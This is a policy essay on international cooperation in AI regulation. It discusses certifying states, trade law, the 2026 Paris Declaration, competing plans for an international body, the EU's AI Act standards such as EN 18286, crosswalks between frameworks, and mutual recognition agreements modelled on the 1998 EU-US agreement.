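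Certifying states has practical advantages. There are fewer than 200 of them, while developers release new models constantly, and an international body that examines a regulator does not need its own inspectors inside every company. Civil aviation already has a similar system, in which the US aviation authority assesses whether other countries oversee their airlines to international standards. Airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. But a state can have a good law and a regulator too small to enforce it. A certificate for a jurisdiction is also even weaker evidence about a particular model than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is about a firm's products.

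The import ban would also face a challenge under trade law. WTO rules restrict import bans and discrimination between countries, with exceptions that include protecting life and health and national security. The best guide is a dispute over American restrictions on shrimp from countries that did not make their fleets protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the US had applied the measure unfairly. The US had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not others, and had in effect required other countries to adopt the same programme as its own. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed other programmes of comparable effectiveness.

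An AI coalition would therefore have a better case if it opened certification to every state, negotiated with the countries it might exclude and accepted different rules that work equally well. But a ban on anything made with the help of uncertified AI would be far broader than one on shrimp. The coalition would struggle to explain why keeping a frontier model safe requires banning, for example, furniture designed with a different, uncertified model.

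Such a ban would also be easy to evade. Inspecting a finished car wouldn't show whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write part of its braking software. A developer could also sell through a subsidiary in a certified country or publish its model's weights for anyone to download. Supporters can reply that large firms have too much to lose from a false declaration. They can add that export controls still reach the developer when border checks fail, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. This reply is strong for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones that developers train more efficiently.

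The hardest case is a leading power that refuses to take part. Canada or Norway could hardly ban every product made with American AI. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, one policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser concluded that middle powers, states with some influence but much less than the US or China, needed a coalition to have any leverage. Another participant had heard from people at the big American labs who wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. That is encouraging, but those employees don't set their companies' policies or Washington's.

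A refusal need not last, however. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In the meantime, a coalition of middle powers could use a milder penalty that it can sustain, such as buying AI for public services only from developers that accept outside evaluation. Governments would still have to check that their procurement treaties allow this, but even a large developer would not want to lose their hospitals and tax offices as customers.

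### Whom to invite first

Kristina Fort compared three possible groups in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024). One is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, another adds China, and the last is open to the whole world. Fort argued that all three could operate at the same time, with government AI safety institutes keeping the groups' work consistent.

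A small group of like-minded states is the quickest to set up. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw on the history of trade and environmental treaties. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent in 1947, while the 125 parties to the round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. Still, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If an AI agreement took that long, any model it had been written for would be obsolete by the time it entered into force.

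But which states are like-minded depends on the subject and can change quickly. The US belonged to the Seoul group in 2024. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US was rejecting attempts to regulate AI, while Canada and nineteen other countries called for stronger oversight at the United Nations. Two months later, the US and nine partners, including India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The US was willing to join a group that protects AI technology from outsiders even while it opposed regulating that technology.

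A group with both the US and China would include the governments of most frontier developers, where the prisoner's dilemma matters most, but its rules might be weak. Cihon and colleagues point to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Its negotiators kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States left anyway. They also cite a US-led partnership of Asian and Pacific countries, which some observers see more favourably. It obtained voluntary climate commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. For AI, this suggests starting with a narrow subject on which the two powers might agree, such as a way to warn each other of serious incidents, and leaving the recognition of certificates for later.

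Opening the group to everyone has advantages over a small club. A standard written by all has a better claim to count as international under WTO rules. Poorer states can also follow one forum more easily than six, while rich states and large companies can send people to all of them. But a single body gives lobbyists a single target, and a public failure may discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues expect that a central institution will have to choose between strong rules and wide membership, though they think a critical mass of states might be able to avoid that choice.

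Mutual recognition is better started with a small group, provided that others can join on published terms. Members save money by accepting one another's test reports, whether or not the US and China take part. The group could do little about a race between American and Chinese developers, so that race is a poor reason to set it up, but waiting for both countries to join would mean giving up the savings as well.

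### The Paris Declaration

The most developed attempt so far is the declaration from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and official list of signatories. Nine states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early press reports counted six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

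The signatories made three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and a public repository of results. They accept that everyone who builds or governs AI is responsible according to their role, and they promise independent evaluation and compliance with national safety standards. They will share information about serious incidents and work on early-warning systems.

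Developers themselves promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which no rule on sales could cover. Their promise to support outside evaluation is much weaker. They need to do so only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives outsiders little access today could argue that it already complies.

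Under the text, signatories promise to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and this wording could be useful for mutual recognition. A Canadian authority could recognise a British or Japanese standard, and a developer that followed it would then be keeping its promise in Canada. But nothing obliges the authority to recognise foreign standards.

The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or body to check whether signatories comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety organisation CeSIA complained about the lack of enforcement power, and notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help. In the terms of the tipping example, signatories give up and gain almost nothing by joining, so even a long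 list of them would put no pressure on the states that stay out.

The United States, China, Google and Meta are missing from the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that it remains open to new endorsements. Letting companies sign was sensible because it brought in OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft without the US government. But those firms are now in the same position as the lone strict state in the second table. If outside evaluation delays one of their models by a month, the declaration does not commit Google or Meta to wait.

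### Competing plans for an international body

Canada wants a permanent institution. At the G7 meeting in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a forum where countries could set AI standards together. Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, Hemmadi reports. The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate its members' financial regulators, and the board's recommendations are not legally binding. By September, Carney's government was promoting a "technology stability board" for AI. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would evaluate models before release and that he had discussed it with other G7 countries, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

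This body would be more intrusive than its model, the Financial Stability Board, which does not test banks' products before they reach customers. It could also save developers a lot of repeated work if members accepted its evaluations in place of their own. It is still unclear whether the body will exist. CityNews' *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon called the need urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked if the plan was confirmed. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have asked EU leaders to support it, according to Uuk.

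Britain is trying the broader G20, which includes both the United States and China. It holds the presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, outlines the compact's goals. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Almost any government could accept goals this broad, so most of the difficulty is in setting the standards that would put them into practice. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

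Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise. This is a good incentive for states that could not afford such a team themselves, and Britain could strengthen it by giving priority to those that adopt the standards. The main drawback is timing, because the G20 leaders will not meet under British leadership until November 2027, and Burnham has said that the world cannot wait until then, The Straits Times reports.

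Hassabis would rather start in one country. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed a US-led standards body funded by AI labs. The body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. His model is FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, so a firm it expels can no longer do that business. An AI body with the same legal backing could hold American labs to common rules without waiting for a treaty, and no lab would fall behind another American lab by complying.

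The result for other countries would be much as Krasner described. They could accept American evaluations or pay to repeat them, but would have little say in what the evaluators looked for. A US-led body could partly avoid this by giving foreign regulators seats and access to full reports if they agreed to recognise its results.

In September 2026 major developers agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They are supposed to arrange partnerships for third-party evaluation by 31 December and set up independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is not known what happens to a company that misses a deadline. Still, the partnerships could bring the American and Paris arrangements closer together even if the US never signs the declaration. For example, if OpenAI hires an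 evaluator to satisfy the White House, Canada or Britain could accept the same evaluator's report.

Google did not sign the Paris Declaration, but in early December it and Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing the companies' own agreement, the Dumfries House Principles. These grew out of a meeting that King Charles III had called in Scotland two months earlier. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding. Google may have had other reasons for its choice, but it fits the general pattern that looser promises attract more signatures.

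None of these initiatives yet includes a promise to accept another country's certificate or test report. The Paris signatories are the most likely to make one, though France, Finland and the Netherlands cannot do so alone, because agreements to recognise foreign assessments under the EU's AI Act are for the EU to conclude. A practical founding group would therefore be the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan. Google and Meta would have to deal with those markets whether or not the companies had signed anything. The four members could begin by accepting one another's reports from outside evaluators of frontier models and publishing the conditions for new members to join.

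## Writing a common standard or mapping one onto another

A founding group of the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could accept one another's evaluation reports only after agreeing what those reports must contain. The members could write one common standard, or keep their own and draw up a crosswalk that matches the requirements in each. The EU has been working on common AI standards for its own member states since before the AI Act became law, and by October 2026 it had given legal effect to one. Crosswalks take far less time, but they can make two requirements look equivalent when only the wording matches.

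### How a European standard gets its legal force

The European Commission starts the process with a request, which the standards bodies may refuse. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Every standard must include an Annex Z that shows which clauses correspond to which articles of the Act and which requirements the standard leaves out.

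JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law, but do not draft or vote.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public enquiry, in which anyone may comment. The members of CEN and CENELEC then normally hold a formal vote, and once ratified, the draft becomes a European standard (EN). Firms can use it at this point, but it has no special legal status.

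The European Commission reviews the finished text next. It told the European Ombudsman that its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which requires, among other things, that tests be reproducible and that the wording leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. The Commission says in its FAQ that this shifts the burden of proof, so authorities have to show that a system falls short instead of the provider having to show that it complies. Member states and the European Parliament can object after the citation, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

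Under Article 41 of the AI Act, if the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and a provider that follows them also gets a presumption of conformity. In February 2026, months after the standards were due, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications and might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It argued that standards reflect a consensus of industry and society, which a text written by officials would lack. That is a fair point, but guidance does not shift the burden of proof, so firms lose more by the delay than the Commission's answer suggests.

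### Who writes the text and who can read it

Private associations are writing a document that is close to legislation, because it shifts the burden of proof. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and objected that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out who its experts worked for.

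The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise from industry, whose firms will be the main users of the standards. It also said that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders can't check this figure because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Some "independents" could be consultants with technology companies as clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't reflect the difference between a company that pays several people to attend every meeting and a charity that sends one person when it can.

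There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. EU funding helps. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its standards work on all subjects, and the European Trade Union Confederation receives €366,000. But the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

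The case for secrecy is weaker. Under the committee's rules, working documents should not leave the participating bodies, and the Commission said it would have to refuse requests for minutes to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected the complainant's suggestion to apply the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the firms that make AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but publishing the names of experts' employers would not exclude anyone.

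The law on public access to standards documents is only partly settled. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested ways to do so. She announced this request two days later in *Commission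 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Standards are still sold despite the Court's ruling. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the quality management standard as a paid download. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, so a firm that files a request should be able to read the text without paying. A firm has no such right before the citation, which is when early movers are preparing. CEN and CENELEC depend partly on selling documents, and the Commission has said it would need to assess how more disclosure would affect their business model. A coalition could avoid the problem by paying for the drafting of its standards and publishing them for free.

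### Missed deadlines and the first cited standard

The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission issued a revised request on 23 June 2025.

Sources give different dates for the new deadline. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides from JTC 21 for a working party of national governments, gives August 2026. The request sets 31 August 2025, and the European Parliament also gives August 2025. The August 2025 deadline left the drafters ten weeks and had already passed when the governments received the slides in September.

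The slides give three reasons for the delay: the subject was new and technically difficult, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientific service, adds that the experts often struggled to agree even on which new standards to start and what each should cover. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found faults in the level of detail, in the structure and scope of individual standards, and in how the standards fitted together.

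In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well.

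The delay in handling comments is probably more serious than the loss of the vote. When a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a mistake that a reviewer spots may be published unchanged. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would see each draft beforehand and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission can also refuse to cite a faulty standard, though this would take longer than correcting the mistake before publication.

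The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the citation took effect on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the first request. The table suggests a more modest view of the standard than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything". The table combines the subjects of the Commission's request with the July 2026 list of drafts in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

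| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Standard | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Unfinished |
| 10 | Datasets and bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | Unfinished |
| 12 | Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Unfinished |
| 13 | Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Unfinished |
| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Unfinished |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Computer vision only (prEN 18281); the list of major projects has no general draft | Unfinished |
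| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Unfinished |
| 17 | Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Unfinished |

EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission also wanted the standards, particularly this one, to cover the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Providers can check the exact coverage in Annex Z and the citation. The request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, whereas the 2026 amendments refer more broadly to "requirements or obligations".

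For the Toronto company and its hiring tool, the most important gap is bias. Suppose the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. A standard can settle how to measure that difference, but whether it is acceptable for women to have four-fifths of men's chance of selection is a question of fairness, and critics object to letting a committee of engineers decide such questions.

The Commission responds that standards bodies must bring in experts on fundamental rights, and that its own review and the right of objection provide political control. But its checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and also to avoid interpreting the law, and it is hard to do both here. A committee that avoids interpreting the law can't set the acceptable gap, so the choice falls to the provider, who has an interest in the outcome. The Joint Research Centre expects something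 similar for accuracy, where standards may be unable to set a threshold for every system and should instead specify how providers choose and justify one. For fairness, a legislature or regulator should set the limit, and the standard should specify how to measure it.

The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, before most of the standards could be ready. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products, a year later than planned. Firms have more time to prepare, but job applicants in Paris have to wait longer for the protection.

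The new dates are fixed, so a further delay to the standards would again leave firms with duties but no standards. If the remaining standards appear by the end of 2026 and the Commission takes three months over each, as it did with EN 18286, it could cite them around the end of March 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have about eight months to apply them. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend or replace it if the drafts are delayed much further.

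A coalition that waited for a complete set of new standards before recognising anything would run the same risk. It would do better to start with one short document, such as a common format for reporting bias test results.

### Why the EU did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

An international standard for AI management already existed when the EU wrote its own. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses and treats risks, trains its staff, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of a system. The organisation may leave out controls it doesn't need if it explains why.

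The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable, mainly because the two define "risk" differently. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management standard usually means uncertainty about whether the organisation will achieve its objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

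Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects a small group of older applicants, who never learn why. They are unlikely to sue, so the risk to the company's objectives is small. But the applicants are still harmed, and the Act requires the provider to deal with that harm.

The Commission's objection is convincing for Article 17. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how a system affects individuals and society, so a conscientious firm would find the problem with older applicants under either standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets the firm set its own criteria for which risks to accept, whereas EN 18286 is part of a system in which the law determines whom the firm must protect.

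International work can still be useful to the EU. The Commission prefers international terminology where it fits, and the Joint Research Centre thought a planned ISO/IEC classification of transparency information could be a solid foundation for the European standard on transparency. ISO and IEC have since published the classification as ISO/IEC 12792:2025.

If the Toronto company already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can keep much of its existing system, including its training records, internal audits and assignment of responsibilities. To satisfy Article 17, it must add a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for designing and testing the tool, and base its risk management on harm to people. It must also monitor the tool after sale, report serious incidents to the authorities, and apply Articles 9 to 15 to the tool itself. It does not need a certificate for EN 18286,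 because providers of hiring tools assess themselves. Small firms may use a simpler quality management system.

Members of a coalition could share some of this work. Japan or Canada could accept ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of good management, and European assessors could reuse the same audit findings where the clauses match. Agreeing that ISO/IEC 42001 is equivalent to the European standard would be a mistake, because it lacks the parts that protect people outside the company.

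### Why frontier models have a code and no standard

The ten standards are for high-risk systems. A hiring tool built on a frontier model has to meet them, but the request does not cover the separate duties of the model's developer. The European Parliament's research service reported in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission has endorsed as a way to comply.

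Timing is one explanation. The duties on these models began to apply in August 2025. Even if the Commission had requested a model standard in May 2023 and received it as quickly as EN 18286, the citation would have come more than a year too late.

The state of the science also makes some standards hard to write. In its request, the Commission asks for standards based on what experts accept as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. That works for logging or document control. But much of the testing for dangerous capabilities in frontier models is still experimental, so a committee would have little settled practice to write down. A code is easier to revise as methods improve.

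In exchange, developers who follow a code do not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited harmonised standard. The 2026 regulation describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", though providers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. If the EU's AI Office doubts a developer's risk management, the developer can use the code to support its case, whereas with a cited harmonised standard the AI Office would have to prove that the developer had fallen short.

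The code also leaves a good deal open to interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risks. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret this commitment. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the assignment of responsibilities into a detailed checklist.

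Canada, Britain and Japan could use such a checklist without waiting for a European standard. If their evaluators and the EU's asked the same questions about who is responsible for risk, a developer could prepare one set of answers. The three countries would still be relying on a code that has little weight under EU law, so each government would need to decide for itself what counts as a satisfactory answer.

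### How to make a crosswalk

A crosswalk can link the requirements of two frameworks that nobody is ready to merge. Its makers first split each framework into single requirements, since one paragraph may require a test, a record and a report. They then pair requirements on the same subject and grade each match as full, partial or absent. A useful crosswalk also records what evidence would satisfy both requirements in a pair, and which version of each framework its makers used.

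In October 2023 Singapore's media and technology regulator and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an early mapping between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both frameworks are voluntary and cover fairness. AI Verify includes tests that compare a model's results for different groups, and NIST's framework calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. One test report could therefore serve as evidence for both. But neither framework sets a limit on how much a system's results may differ between groups, so the mapping does not show that a system acceptable in Singapore would be acceptable in the United States.

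A newer comparison involves the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Participating organisations publish reports on how they manage AI risks, using a questionnaire run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD launched version 2.0 of this reporting framework, known as HAIP, in May 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes how the French safety organisation CeSIA mapped the framework onto the AI Act and the Code of Practice. The paper reports that 80 per cent of the framework's questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of those questions align strongly or partly.

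The 58% applies only to the 80% of questions that concern something in the EU rules, so the overlap is smaller than it looks. Out of 100 questions, about 46 align at least partly with the EU rules (0.58 × 80), about 34 share a subject with them but don't align even partly, and 20 have no counterpart. The 46 include partial matches, so the number of strong matches must be lower.

Ségerie and Salter conclude that firms can reuse evidence from EU compliance when they write a HAIP report. That seems right, but reusing a HAIP report to show EU compliance works less well. A company could truthfully state in its public HAIP report that one employee reviews its risks once a year, and still fall far short of Commitment 8.

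Even a new crosswalk can be out of date. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) maps the Act onto a private set of controls for organisations that adopt AI. It uses a good format, marking 17 of 31 items as directly met, 13 as partly met and one as out of scope, with a level of confidence for each. Saxton drafted it with the help of AI on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day, but its entry for Article 4 still describes a duty to make sure that staff are sufficiently AI-literate. The July amendments had already replaced that duty with a weaker one, under which firms must take measures that support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A firm that followed the crosswalk would still comply, but it would do more than the law requires.

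The table shows how these three pairs could look with the differences written down.

| Subject | First text | Second text | Evidence both could use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI Verify: tests that compare results between groups | NIST: evaluate fairness and bias, document the results | Report of the test | Neither sets an acceptable gap |
| Responsibility for risk | HAIP 2.0: public report on how the organisation manages risk | EU code, Commitment 8: assign and resource four responsibilities | Description of roles | HAIP asks for disclosure; the code requires the arrangements themselves |
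| AI literacy | Saxton's controls: a baseline for all staff, with records of completion | AI Act, Article 4: measures that support AI literacy | Training records | The Act no longer demands a sufficient level |

Sometimes both texts use the same word for different things. In the Commission's request, "accuracy" means how well a system performs the task its provider designed it for, and the request warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. If 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable and a hiring tool rejects everybody, its statistical accuracy is 95 per cent because it is right about 950 people, but it has found none of the suitable candidates. If a crosswalk matched the two meanings, this result would count as evidence that the tool works.

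Two regulators can reduce this danger by making the crosswalk together and testing it on a few real files. Each would assess the same file under its own rules, and they would correct any entry where their conclusions differed or mark it as a partial match. They could then publish a list of the documents each will accept from the other, so the Toronto company would know which parts of its file it could submit to both.

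## Recognising certificates issued abroad

Two regulators can list the documents they will accept from each other, but the list saves the Toronto company work only while both choose to honour it. A mutual recognition agreement obliges them to do so. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 such agreements but found that hardly anyone reports on how well they work.

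Under almost all mutual recognition agreements, countries accept only that a foreign body is competent to check products against the importing country's rules, so the importing country keeps its rules and its level of protection. Correia de Brito and colleagues found just two arrangements in which countries accept each other's rules, the EU's internal market and the one between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually close economic integration and shared political institutions.

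### What an agreement contains

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has a general framework and six annexes, one for each sector. Suppose the EU and Canada copied the framework for AI, and Canada wanted a laboratory in Montreal to check face-recognition systems for the European market.

An annex would first have to define the products, laws and checking procedures it covers. For software, it should also state whether a certificate still counts after an update, an issue there was no reason to address in the 1998 framework.

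The Montreal laboratory would apply European rules. Article 4 of the 1998 agreement rules out general acceptance of the other side's standards or regulations, and the EU's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* with Australia contains nearly the same sentence. A firm that sells in both markets must still meet two sets of rules, but one laboratory can check both and do the common part of the work once.

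Canada would propose the laboratory for the list in writing, and the EU would have 60 days to confirm or oppose it. If the EU produced documented evidence that the laboratory was not competent, or asked for 30 more days to examine such evidence, the laboratory would stay off the list for the time being. Once it was listed, Canada would have to audit it regularly. The two sides would compare their methods and could agree to audit it together.

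Each side must announce changes to its law at least 60 days before they take effect, unless safety requires faster action. An authority that bans or recalls a product has 15 days to inform the other side. Fifteen days is too long for AI, because a flaw in a popular system can affect users in every market on the same day. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and regulators could set a similar deadline for informing each other.

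Suppose French officials now find that the laboratory has passed systems that often misidentify older women. They can ban any of these systems at once, because the agreement leaves regulators free to act against an unsafe product even if it is certified. To stop relying on the laboratory itself, the EU must send Canada a reasoned objection, and the laboratory gets a chance to reply. A committee for the sector has ten days to settle the matter. If it fails, the Joint Committee has another ten days. Each side has one vote on that committee, and decisions must be unanimous. If the two sides still disagree, the EU can have the laboratory suspended even if Canada objects.

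So the EU could stop accepting the laboratory's new certificates after about twenty days. Removing the laboratory permanently is harder. If Canada defends its competence, the laboratory stays on the list but remains suspended until both sides agree on its future. This is a sensible balance for AI too, because a regulator can act quickly on a serious doubt but can't permanently expel a foreign laboratory that competes with its own.

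Certificates issued before a suspension normally remain valid unless a regulator objects on grounds such as health or safety. The agreement's Joint Committee (2003) repeated this rule in a decision on two lists of assessment bodies. An AI agreement should probably also require a quick review of these certificates, because one certificate may cover a system that thousands of organisations use.

Either side can also suspend a whole annex if it loses market access because the other side has broken its obligations, or if the other side no longer has authorities capable of carrying out the agreement. It can do the same if its products are shut out because its assessment bodies have not been recognised under the other side's new checking requirements.

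A jurisdiction has to accept another's laboratories only if it has agreed to in writing. If the EU accepts Canadian laboratories and Canada accepts Japanese ones, that does not oblige the EU to accept Japanese ones. The proposed founding group of the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan would therefore need six bilateral agreements or a single agreement covering all four.

### How the EU-US agreement worked out

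Correia de Brito and colleagues report that by 2016 only two of the six annexes were in operation, and they covered a fifth of the trade value the agreement was supposed to cover. The medicines annex has since recovered, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) from the EU's medicines agency, EMA.

| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In operation in 2016 |
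| Electromagnetic compatibility | In operation in 2016 |
| Electrical safety | EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Recreational craft | Out of operation since 2006 |
| Medicines (factory inspections) | Stalled until 2017; all EU states included for human medicines since 2019 |
| Medical devices | Not working in 2016 |

Electromagnetic compatibility concerns whether a device disturbs other equipment or is disturbed by it. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that agreements on telecoms and electronics are so common because devices must work together and delays are expensive when production is spread over several countries. The type of test probably helps too, because a laboratory compares a measurement with a fixed limit and another competent laboratory should get nearly the same result. Accepting a foreign report therefore requires little trust.

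The electrical safety annex broke down over who should inspect the laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use electrical devices tested and certified by a laboratory it recognises. The EU expected OSHA to rely on European authorities' inspections of laboratories in Europe. After numerous consultations failed, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) suspended the EU's obligations under the annex, on the grounds that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories.

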